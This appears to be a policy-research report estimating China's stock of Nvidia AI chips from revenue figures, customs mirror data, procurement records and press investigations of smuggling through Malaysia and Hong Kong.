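Epoch AI's share of about 20% covers the A800 and H800 together. At $12,000 per A800 and $30,000 per H800, Chinese buyers would have paid $4.9 billion for the quantities that ChinaTalk uses. If that was a fifth of Nvidia's compute revenue, the company earned about $25 billion from compute over the year or so when both chips were legal. This is plausible, since its annual compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024.

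The split of the $4.9 billion between the A800 and the H800 is less certain, but it has little effect on the estimate of China's computing power. Moving $1 billion from the A800 to the H800 removes about 83,000 A800s, worth 26,000 H100e, and adds about 33,000 H800s, worth 33,000 H100e. The number of chips falls by 50,000, but computing power rises by only 7,000 H100e, so the H100e total for these two chips is more reliable than the chip count.

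### Nvidia's statement about Hopper and Blackwell

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. Each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon, and Huang counted each piece as a GPU, so his Blackwell figure equals 3 million chips by the usual count. Epoch AI could check its model against these figures.

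Both figures exclude China, as Epoch AI points out, even though the H800 and H20 are also Hopper chips. If the 4 million included China's 1.6 million, the rest of the world would have bought only 2.4 million. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's revenue from H100s and H200s at $126 billion, so they would have cost more than $50,000 each, but nearly every report puts the price between $20,000 and $40,000.

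The statement can't confirm the number of H20s, but it provides a check on the method used to estimate it. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million H100s and H200s, about 8% more than Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% fewer than his. The combined total of 6.84 million was within 3% of the 7 million Huang disclosed. One possible reason for the two differences is that the model assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, though Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's comments on the split were fairly specific.

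Epoch AI's estimate for Hopper was accurate partly because two errors offset each other. Huang said the 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's revenue figure was 26% higher, which alone would make the chip count too high, and its average price was about 17% higher, which alone would make the count too low. Huang's numbers were probably rounded, so the real errors may be smaller.

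Errors in the H20 calculation might not cancel out in the same way. If Epoch AI overestimated the H20's fiscal 2025 revenue by 26% but had the right price, the total would be about 1.27 million chips instead of 1.49 million. That scenario assumes a large error, and the true number is probably closer to 1.5 million, because Epoch AI's estimate of the H20's revenue share matches the figure Nvidia published for the only quarter in which it disclosed one.

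### The H20s that Nvidia could not sell

After the April 2025 license requirement, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and for supplies it had already agreed to buy. The charge was smaller than the $5.5 billion Nvidia had first warned of (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*), because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials.

Nvidia values its inventory at cost, so dividing the $4.5 billion charge by the H20's selling price, which gives about 390,000 chips, understates the number. If an H20 cost Nvidia half its selling price, the charge would correspond to about 790,000 chips. At the 73% gross margin Nvidia earned on all its products in the previous quarter, it would be nearly 1.5 million. Some of these chips existed only as materials or purchase commitments, and none should be added to China's holdings. But the charge shows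 that Nvidia was preparing to supply H20s on roughly the scale that the revenue method implies for the year before.

The $2.5 billion of H20s that Nvidia could not ship that quarter is easier to convert into a number of chips, because it is valued at selling prices. It comes to about 220,000 chips. If Nvidia had shipped these as well as the 400,000 or so that it did ship, Chinese companies would have received more than 600,000 in three months, over twice the quarterly average for the previous year. A count based on orders would have included the 220,000 that did not ship.

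Later forecasts of H20 sales were even further off. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, although it sold some of its stock elsewhere. Nvidia said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s (about 175,000 to 440,000 chips) the following quarter if geopolitical issues were resolved. Actual sales were about $50 million, or about 4,400 chips, according to VectorShift's summary of the November earnings call. The large purchase orders Nvidia had hoped for never came. Licensed H20s therefore add less than 0.5% to the 1.5 million.

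### How other analysts compare

In February 2025, Reuters reported that analysts estimated Nvidia's 2024 shipments at about 1 million H20s, worth more than $12 billion. Epoch AI's method gives 1.09 million for roughly February 2024 through January 2025. The agreement is reassuring but not surprising, because the analysts' figures imply about $12,000 per chip, the same price Epoch AI's method uses. If that price is wrong, both counts are probably wrong in the same direction.

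Blablová and Rahman also cite estimates that roughly 1 million Nvidia chips were legally delivered to China in 2024. They describe most of these as H800s and H20s, but the US barred the H800 in October 2023, so almost all of the made-for-China chips delivered in 2024 must have been H20s. Their figure may well come from the same analysts, and if so, it adds little independent support.

Nvidia has not disclosed how many H20s it shipped, so no one can say with confidence who forecast shipments most accurately. Price estimates are easier to check. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put the average selling price of both the H100 and H200 at $24,000 in 2024, while CNBC reported that analysts generally put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. Huang's figures later implied an average of $25,000 for Hopper chips outside China. SemiAnalysis came closest, ahead of Epoch AI's central estimate for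 2024 of about $28,000. The research firm's estimates therefore deserve some extra weight where Nvidia has published nothing, though it could still be wrong about the number of H20s.

### Licensed H200s

ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its total in April 2026 because they were unconfirmed and their regulatory status was unresolved. Events since then have justified that decision. By May, Washington had approved about ten buyers for up to 100,000 H200s each, or up to about 1 million in total. Counting them all, at one H100e each, would have more than tripled China's legal total.

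In mid-July a US trade official told a congressional hearing that only a very small quantity of H200s had shipped to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Every purchase also needed approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. AsiaOne reports that in July Chinese officials told companies they could have limited numbers of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in all. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips for running models.

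Nvidia's accounts give a better idea of how many H200s it sold. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first licensed H200s made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-center revenue in the quarter to July 26, or less than $890 million. At $25,600 each, Epoch AI's central price for H100s and H200s in 2025, that is fewer than 35,000 chips.

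The next quarter's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would amount to about 94,000 H200s at the same price, or 80,000 to 109,000 using Epoch AI's price range of $22,000 to $30,000. The number would be lower if Nvidia charged Chinese buyers more to recover the 25% tariff, or if the $2.4 billion included server parts. Nvidia's August forecast assumed no data-center compute revenue from China, so a researcher who relied on it would have missed all of these chips. They were also easy to overlook because Nvidia's worldwide data-center revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion.

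A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be on the mainland. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. AsiaOne reported that "several" companies had each received about that many by November. If "several" means three to five, some 30,000 to 50,000 H200s had reached the mainland through openly reported deliveries.

| Stage | H200s | Basis |
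|---|---|---|
| Allowed under US licenses | Up to 1,000,000 | About ten companies, up to 100,000 each |
| Stored in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 | Two unnamed people |
| Possible total of Beijing's approvals | Under 200,000 | Press report, July |
| Sold by Nvidia through October 25 | About 94,000 to 129,000 | Revenue divided by $25,600 |
| Delivered to the mainland | Perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 | Reports of about 10,000 per company |

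The licenses allowed 20 to 30 times as many H200s as reporters have traced to mainland China. Nvidia sold little more than a tenth of the number allowed.

Nvidia may still own most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. In August it reportedly held about 500,000 H200s made largely for Chinese customers. Nvidia would not record revenue for unsold chips, so a large stock in Hong Kong could exist alongside only $2.4 billion of quarterly sales. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and the two reports may not refer to the same chips.

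If Nvidia delivers the 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards on order, anyone who divides its Chinese revenue by the price of an H20 could count these weaker products as AI accelerators. AsiaOne puts the cards' combined sticker price at more than $35 billion, nearly twice the estimated revenue from every H20 sold through April 2025. That works out at about $11,700 per card, almost exactly the price of an H20.

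The H200s known to have reached the mainland so far raise the total for legally sold Nvidia chips from about 441,000 H100e to between 470,000 and 490,000. Those 30,000 to 50,000 H200s equal 200,000 to 330,000 H20s in arithmetic speed. If Beijing let in the whole Hong Kong stock, the total could quickly pass 1 million H100e.

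## Customs and procurement records

Nvidia's accounts can show chips as Chinese purchases only if the company knew the buyers were Chinese. Smuggled servers still have to cross borders, and customs offices usually keep some record of them. Some researchers compare national trade totals, which cover huge sums but give little detail about the goods shipped. Others search tenders and shipping records for restricted chips by name, which identifies a small number of chips with near certainty.

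### Customs codes and mirror data

Most countries classify traded goods with the Harmonized System, a shared list of six-digit codes that each country can extend with its own digits. The list has no six-digit code for AI chips or AI servers. The heading for computers, 8471, covers everything from laptops to AI servers.

Researchers therefore use the nearest codes as stand-ins. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, uses 854231 (processors and controllers) for AI chips and 847180 for servers. World imports under the chip code were $304 billion in 2023, about eight times Nvidia's data-center compute revenue for roughly the same year, because the code also covers processors for phones, cars and many other products. The server code is narrower, at $35 billion, but exporters may file AI servers under a neighboring code for processing units, or half-built ones as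 computer parts. For *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) had to build a language-model tool to decide which ten-digit US codes cover goods for AI infrastructure. Goods under that broad definition made up 23% of US imports in 2025.

Dividing a shipment's value by the number of units helps identify AI servers, because a server with eight AI chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, many times the price of an ordinary one.

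Mirror data are two records of the same trade flow, one from the exporting country and one from the importing country. They rarely match exactly, even when everyone reports honestly. Normally only the importer's figure includes freight and insurance. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, and the two customs offices may classify the same goods under different codes.

The two countries may also disagree about where the goods came from. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), explains that China lists imports by the country that made them, while Taiwan lists exports by the place it ships them to. If a dealer buys a server built in Taiwan, has it delivered to Malaysia and then sends it on to China, Taiwan will list an export to Malaysia and China will list an import from Taiwan. The report found that China records 75 times as much server trade from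 Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. This suggests that few servers go directly from Taiwan to China, but a legal server that went through Hong Kong would widen the gap just as much as a smuggled one.

### Malaysia's surge in 2025

Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier and more than 500 times as much as in March 2023. Lennart Heim, who studies AI computing power, found the figures in Taiwan's trade statistics, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reports a higher figure for April, $2.74 billion. It describes the goods as GPUs and gives $1.96 billion for March, so the two articles' figures may not cover exactly the same customs codes.

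Many people suspected that the servers were going on to China. TrendForce (2025) noted that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia had already jumped in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its controls. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, said Washington wanted assurance that servers reached the right data centers and did "not suddenly move to another ship." Taipei Times (2025) adds that Singapore was then investigating where some servers had ended up after suppliers allegedly sent them to Malaysia.

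Another explanation is that buyers were rushing to import servers before new export limits took effect. In January, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most countries, including Malaysia, from May 15. The Trump administration withdrew the rule days before that date, too late to affect orders for March and April. A rush would explain why so many servers arrived that spring, but not who was going to use them, because smugglers had as much reason to beat the deadline as other buyers.

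Malaysia's own data centers could have used many of these chips. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) put the country's data-center capacity at about 1.3 gigawatts, with another 3 gigawatts under development. At $28,000 per H100e, the January, March and April imports would amount to about 208,000 H100e. At 1.4 kilowatts each, these would need about 290 megawatts, a tenth of the capacity under development. So the argument that the chips couldn't have stayed in the country is much weaker for Malaysia than for Singapore.

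Malaysia also builds servers. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in the southern state of Johor in 2023. Super Micro's new lines there started shipping at the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Some of the imports from Taiwan may have gone into racks that were then exported to the United States or Europe.

Data centers and factories could probably account for most of the surge in shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia, but the figures are also consistent with billions of dollars of diversion. Evidence of smuggling has to come from shipments from Malaysia to China, which these figures don't cover.

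### The $3.2 billion gap

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by Epoch AI on September 17, 2026, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records. It found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Someone who moves restricted servers through Malaysia has a good reason to hide them from Malaysian customs, which cooperates with Washington, but less reason to hide them from Chinese customs, because the US export controls aren't Chinese law. The servers may therefore be declared as something else when they leave Malaysia and as servers when they arrive in China.

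Malaysian customs has since intercepted two shipments of AI servers declared as other goods. In June 2026 it seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport containing AI chips worth 52.9 million ringgit, or about $13 million. The paperwork described them as "computer components" bound for another destination in Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) adds that officers found the servers in the airport's free trade zone. In October customs intercepted another $12.2 million of servers, labelled as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If either shipment had reached China, Malaysia's trade records would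 have understated its server exports by the shipment's full value.

The seizures are small compared with the $3.2 billion gap, which averages about $133 million a month over two years. Each seizure equals roughly three days' worth. Neither report names China as the destination.

Dealers also had less reason to lie on customs declarations for much of the period. The Diplomat noted in June 2025 that Malaysia did not yet treat Nvidia servers as controlled goods. Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips that July, so for the first year and a half a dealer could have declared a server correctly without breaking Malaysian export law. Some would still have lied to hide the shipment from Nvidia and the US government.

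### Innocent explanations

Freight, insurance and timing can't explain much of the gap. If freight and insurance added 10% to the value of each server, the $0.6 billion in Malaysia's records would become $0.66 billion in China's. For timing to account for the rest, about $3 billion of servers would have had to leave Malaysia in the last days of 2023 and arrive in 2024.

Malaysia's server factories are a more serious possibility. If a factory in Johor sells ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore or Hong Kong, which resells them to a Chinese company, Malaysia records exports to Singapore or Hong Kong, but China records imports from Malaysia because the servers were made there. Their whole value then appears in the gap, even though nobody has lied or broken a rule. The factories are big enough for this to matter, since the gap averages $1.6 billion a year and Super Micro's lines at full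 capacity would produce $6 billion of servers a year, even at only $100,000 a rack.

Some of the servers could also have contained H20s, which needed no American license during the first 15 months of the period.

China lists imports by country of manufacture, which creates another difficulty. If Chinese customs does this consistently, smuggled servers built in Taiwan should appear as imports from Taiwan, even if they passed through Malaysia. The $3.8 billion would then consist of servers built in Malaysia and miss much of the traffic people suspected because of the 2025 surge. It can include smuggled Taiwanese servers only if importers declared Malaysia as the country of origin. That may well happen, since smugglers' papers are unreliable about a server's origin, but the two totals don't show how often.

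Prices are the best way to tell AI servers from ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues calculated that servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, more than servers going to the United States. They conclude that AI servers make up much of the trade, since ordinary servers are far cheaper. However, a customs "unit" may be a full rack, and a rack of 40 ordinary servers at $10,000 each would also cost $400,000. The averages also did not rise steeply until 2026, so they are weaker evidence about the servers in Juniewicz's figures for 2024 and 2025. The servers that Malaysia seized in June 2026 held chips worth about $180,000 per machine, roughly half the average that SemiAnalysis found.

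Given these points, smuggled AI chips probably account for part of the $3.2 billion, but their share could be anywhere from a small fraction to nearly all of it. Juniewicz's title describes the data only as "consistent with" smuggling, and two national totals can't support a much stronger conclusion.

Better evidence may soon come from Malaysia, which says it is working with Singapore and the United States to curb chip smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Malaysia will also review past shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs, according to a November 19 report (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Investigators with access to individual export forms could check whether a "computer component" leaving Malaysia matches a server arriving in China.

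SemiAnalysis cites a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries covered by the November 2026 export rule. If China's server imports from Malaysia then collapse in early 2027 while Malaysia's factories keep shipping ordinary servers, AI chips probably made up most of the earlier trade.

### Turning the gap into chips

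As an illustration, the $3.2 billion would buy about 103,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each, which is near the middle of the usual price range for an H100. The next table shows how much the number changes under other assumptions.

| What the $3.2 billion bought | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips at $31,000 each | 103,000 | 103,000 |
| The same chips in servers that cost 38% more than the chips alone | 75,000 | 75,000 |
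| B200s at $69,000 each, including equipment | 46,000 | 116,000 |
| Half ordinary servers, half Hopper chips at $31,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 |

Assuming the chips are Blackwell rather than Hopper halves the estimated number of chips but barely changes the estimated computing power. The assumed share of ordinary servers affects computing power much more. If importers understated their prices to save on China's 13% value-added tax, the true numbers would be higher in every row.

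At the top of this range, the gap would account for about an eighth of the roughly 900,000 H100e of foreign chips in ChinaTalk's estimate. Adding it to the chips in court cases could count the same machines twice. In the Super Micro case, American prosecutors allege that employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was sending them on to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing on the export controls, describes a route through Taiwan and Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, the same years as the gap. The gap may also overlap with the imports of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers reportedly hold far fewer chips than the company bought.

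How much the gap and the Super Micro case overlap depends partly on the origin that importers declared. If they declared Malaysia, the $3.2 billion could already include the entire $2.5 billion. If they declared Taiwan, China would have recorded those servers as imports from Taiwan instead, and the two amounts could add up to $5.7 billion, or about 184,000 chips at $31,000 each. The customs totals alone are not enough to determine which is closer to the truth.

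Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public trade statistics for 2026 at at least $11 billion or so. If all of it was spent on eight-chip AI servers at $400,000 each, it would have bought 220,000 chips in less than a year. This assumption is generous because the customs code includes ordinary servers and SemiAnalysis describes only "many" of the shipments as direct imports into China. But SemiAnalysis also believes that the largest smuggling route is re-export from the United States, which a comparison of Malaysian and Chinese records would mostly miss.

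Some diverted chips don't stay in China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong, and at least one says its chips came from Malaysia. These are sales offers rather than confirmed deliveries, so the number of chips reaching Russia this way is unknown.

### Records that name the chip

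A purchase contract can sometimes show that a particular server contained a restricted chip, which national totals can't do. Chinese public universities publish many of their larger purchases, and C4ADS searched these records for Nvidia models that the United States restricts. In September 2026 it reported that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 such chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million in total. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry.

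The chips were hard to spot because they were parts of contracts worth millions of dollars and the sellers had no credentials as Nvidia suppliers. The average price was about $30,000 per chip, close to the $31,000 in the illustration, but it covers different models, so it doesn't show whether buyers paid a premium for smuggled goods.

Fifty-six chips would fill seven ordinary eight-chip servers. The $3.2 billion gap could correspond to more than 1,800 times as many chips. C4ADS traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Southeast Asia and India. That is about 0.4% of the gap, although the shipments cover a longer period and more countries.

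The difference doesn't prove either number is wrong. Private companies such as ByteDance don't have to publish tenders, and they buy far more chips than universities do. A smuggler can leave the model number off a shipping form, as whoever declared the seized servers in Kuala Lumpur did. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

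The named chips cannot be scaled up to a reliable total, because the shipping records do not show what fraction of all diversions they cover. The $13.4 million would imply a total of $134 million if the records covered a tenth of diversions, but about $2.7 billion, not far below the whole Malaysian gap, if they covered one in 200. Careless smugglers are also more likely to appear in the records than careful ones.

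Records that name buyers are most useful for showing which buyers received restricted chips, when, and at what price. They also give investigators companies to look into. For a national count, they provide only a very low minimum.

### Following chips out of Taiwan

On October 27, 2026, Epoch AI released a database that uses trade statistics to cover the whole world instead of one route. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the database combines customs records with domestic production figures to estimate where AI chips end up. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

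The method works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, as the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains. A researcher can therefore start from Taiwan and follow the goods outward, which is easier than searching every border for chips of unknown origin. Unlike Nvidia's revenue tables, this method can also detect servers that smugglers buy through front companies, because Chinese customs may record them when they arrive. It misses servers that dealers hide from customs in both countries.

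China's share is about 18% by number of chips and about 10% by computing power, so the average chip China acquired is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. This is consistent with the H20 having been China's main legal Nvidia chip and with China also using weaker chips of its own.

The 10% share gives a rough minimum for China's total AI chips. Jensen Huang's figures for Hopper and Blackwell convert to about 11.5 million H100e shipped outside China by October 2025. If those were all the AI chips in the rest of the world, a 10% share would give China about 1.3 million H100e. The real number should be higher, because Google and other companies also make AI chips and Epoch AI's data run into 2026. But that number includes Chinese-made chips, which the published share doesn't separate from Nvidia's. The share also doesn't separate smuggled chips from legal ones, so it can't replace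 an estimate of smuggling.

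## Reporting on the black market inside China

Smuggled servers are usually resold once they reach China, and journalists have found this stage easier to observe than the border crossing. The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Information and the Financial Times each investigated the trade between July 2024 and July 2025. Their reports leave little doubt that the trade exists and that single deals can involve thousands of chips. They are much weaker evidence of how many chips China has received in total.

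### Why dealers talk to reporters

*With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* (Swanson and Fu), a shortened version of the New York Times investigation, reports that China "does not consider such sales illegal." DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, adds that Chinese rules allow the chips to be imported if the importer clears customs and pays the taxes. A dealer in Shenzhen can therefore advertise for customers with little risk. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the American hardware-review site Gamers Nexus, draws on conversations with middlemen, users and repair shops that salvage parts from the dead circuit boards of banned chips.

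Large buyers are more discreet. Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters in April 2026 that many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear American sanctions. Reporters therefore learn much less about the companies that could afford the most chips than about small dealers.

### The investigations of 2024

There was little chip smuggling to investigate before 2024. Almost nobody in China needed smuggled chips in bulk while Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800 there, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Industry sources told CSIS that large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024. Reports from 2023 describe sales of tens of chips, mostly A100s. Dealers could have stockpiled A100s legally before the October 2022 ban, as Grunewald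 and Fist (2025) point out in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank.

In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips online, and its reporters contacted 25 of them. Buyers could usually get chips within weeks, and some sellers offered eight-chip servers for around $300,000, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024). Many sellers handled only dozens of chips a month. One student earned $600 for carrying six chips through Singapore customs. Semafor concluded that the quantities would suit a start-up or a research institute but not a technology giant.

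The New York Times followed in August. Its reporters found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and interviewed 11 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). One vendor in Shenzhen told Swanson and Fu that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Another business owner said he had moved servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed them photos and a message from his supplier arranging the delivery for $103 million, which are stronger evidence than his word alone but weaker than a delivery record. C4ADS also searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for the newspaper and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips.

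The same month, The Information, an American technology publication, described a bigger order. An electric appliance company in eastern China had ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. Grunewald and Fist summarize how the scheme worked:

1. The buyer placed the order with a broker in Malaysia, who helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address.
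2. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data center and installed the servers there, in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them.
3. Some weeks later, the servers left the data center for China.

CSIS reports that The Information interviewed participants in eight separate H100 smuggling networks, and that each provided evidence of completed transactions worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 per chip, the eight networks together would have sold at least 16,000 H100s. The account of a student carrying six chips in his luggage can also be accurate, because small dealers and large brokers serve different customers.

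The investigations report similar numbers of visible dealers but differ on how much a typical dealer sells. If 70 dealers each sold 30 chips a month, China would receive about 25,000 a year. If each sold 250 a month, slightly more than the smaller order size in the New York Times report, it would receive 210,000. Models that multiply the number of dealers by sales per dealer are therefore subject to the same uncertainty.

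### One billion dollars in three months

The Financial Times investigation of July 2025 produced the first large total, finding that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia AI chips into China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) lists the evidence as sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals. The total involved some estimation, as Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) reports that the contracts showed shipments "estimated to be more than" $1 billion.

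DigiTimes reports that a rack of eight B200s costs 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, or about $420,000 to $490,000. If the whole $1 billion was spent on these racks, it bought 16,000 to 19,000 B200s, equivalent to 41,000 to 48,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that only 55% of the chips were B200s and estimates a total of about 24,000 chips, but its figure of 44,000 H100e is in the middle of that H100e range. Total computing power hardly depends on the mix of chips, so this is one of the easier press figures to convert.

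Nvidia sold roughly 400,000 H20s, equivalent to about 60,000 H100e, in the quarter when the restriction began. Measured by arithmetic speed, the chips smuggled over three months could have replaced nearly 75% of those sales.

One distributor, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of the total, or about 7,000 B200s at the same prices. A year earlier, Semafor had considered the trade too small for a technology giant. Either the trade had grown very quickly, or reporters in 2024 had mostly met its smaller dealers.

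Nvidia replied that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that building data centers from smuggled products was a losing proposition, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Later American prosecutions undermine the first claim. The second may be right about cost, but the contracts suggest buyers were willing to pay.

### The count of online listings

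Grunewald and Fist tried a more systematic approach. They ran automated searches for H100s and H200s on the Chinese shopping sites JD.com and Taobao, and on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum that people often use as a marketplace. They then checked each result by hand, which left 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards.

Some sellers on Baidu Tieba also gave the size of their stock. The average was about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives:

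57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

The often-repeated figure of about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024 comes from online listings. Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable." They think some listings were fake or offered counterfeits, and that the largest sales never appeared online because big buyers get better terms by negotiating directly with suppliers. They treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

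That caution is justified, because the stock figures are hard to believe. A stock of 1,200 chips would fill 150 servers, which would cost $45 million at the Wall Street Journal's price. Fifty-seven such dealers would hold more than $2.5 billion in unsold goods. Grunewald and Fist's survey of news reports found average sales of only about 200 chips per vendor per year, so the average server listing offered six years' worth of sales. And 98,400 unsold chips would be 70% of the 140,000 that they estimate smugglers brought in during 2024. Many sellers probably listed chips they hoped to obtain from a supplier rather than chips they already had.

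A Chinese start-up founder told the Financial Times in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. That number matches the listing count but doesn't confirm it, because the founder was guessing at all the H100s in China, including those in use, while the listings covered only chips for sale.

### Double counting and unseen purchases

Sellers have a reason to exaggerate their stock, since a dealer who claims a large one looks more reliable to buyers. Reporters can ask for photos or contracts, but they can rarely count the chips. Accounts also differ on the 25 dealers in the Wall Street Journal investigation. Epoch AI says the reporters contacted them, while Grunewald and Fist write that the reporters were able to verify them.

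Several dealers can also offer the same stock. If a supplier in Hong Kong has 500 chips and ten dealers in Shenzhen can order from him, their listings may add up to 5,000. One dealer may run several storefronts. Grunewald and Fist found nearly two listings per vendor, with about as many vendors as the Wall Street Journal had found. Some of those vendors probably sold both servers and cards, but others may have listed the same goods twice.

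Reports of completed sales can also count the same chips twice. When a broker sells servers to a dealer who resells them to a data center, two people can truthfully describe the same chips to two reporters. The $103 million shipment in The New York Times could be one of the deals that The Information heard about, since both publications were interviewing smugglers in the same year. Epoch AI can't tell how many of the servers in the Financial Times investigation reappear in a later American indictment. Many of the racks on offer were Supermicro machines, but dealers could have obtained those from more than one smuggling operation.

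All of these errors make the count too high, but purchases that reporters don't see make it too low. A company that sets up its own front company abroad and ships the servers to itself doesn't need a dealer, and nobody involved has any reason to talk. Epoch AI estimates that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and brokers, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%. If the share is 82%, a perfect count of dealers' sales would have to rise by about 22% to include private purchases, and if it is 57%, by 75%.

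Epoch AI supports its high share by noting that every known smuggling case involved middlemen. This evidence is only moderately reassuring, because a scheme with more participants is more likely to be discovered.

Adding up only the deals with explicit quantities gives a more cautious figure. Epoch AI's list of resale cases includes the orders of about 2,000 and 2,400 H100s, another of 4,800 by a broker who goes by Mike, and a few dozen A100s. With the Financial Times total, they come to about 33,000 chips, or 53,000 H100e, by July 2025. Not all of these deliveries are confirmed, and a total of several hundred thousand would require a great deal of unreported trade.

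### Prices as a signal of supply

When smugglers bring in plenty of chips, competition between dealers should keep prices in China close to those in the United States, and the price gap should grow as chips become scarce. Prices therefore help show whether smuggling is keeping up with demand, but not how many chips are arriving.

Evidence from 2024 suggests that supply was ample. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips weren't much more expensive than legal ones in the United States, and that delivery took weeks, not months. Prices were higher in the large deals. The appliance company paid $50,000 per chip, or $400,000 per server, a third more than the Wall Street Journal's dealers were asking. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's.

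Renting was also cheap. The Financial Times found in September 2024 that Chinese data centers rented out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. The low price is poor evidence of smuggling because Nvidia had legally sold China about 200,000 A100s, along with the similar A800s.

The H20 restriction of April 2025 does not seem to have caused a lasting shortage, which would have pushed prices up. TrendForce, citing the Chinese news service Cailian, reports that H20s stayed on the market at high prices. On July 15, as the restriction was ending, a distributor quoted 1.25 million yuan for a server with a high-memory version of the chip, almost the same as in early March. News that sales would resume may already have lowered the July price, though traders expected little change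 once they did. Dealers probably still had stock from Nvidia's heavy shipments before the restriction.

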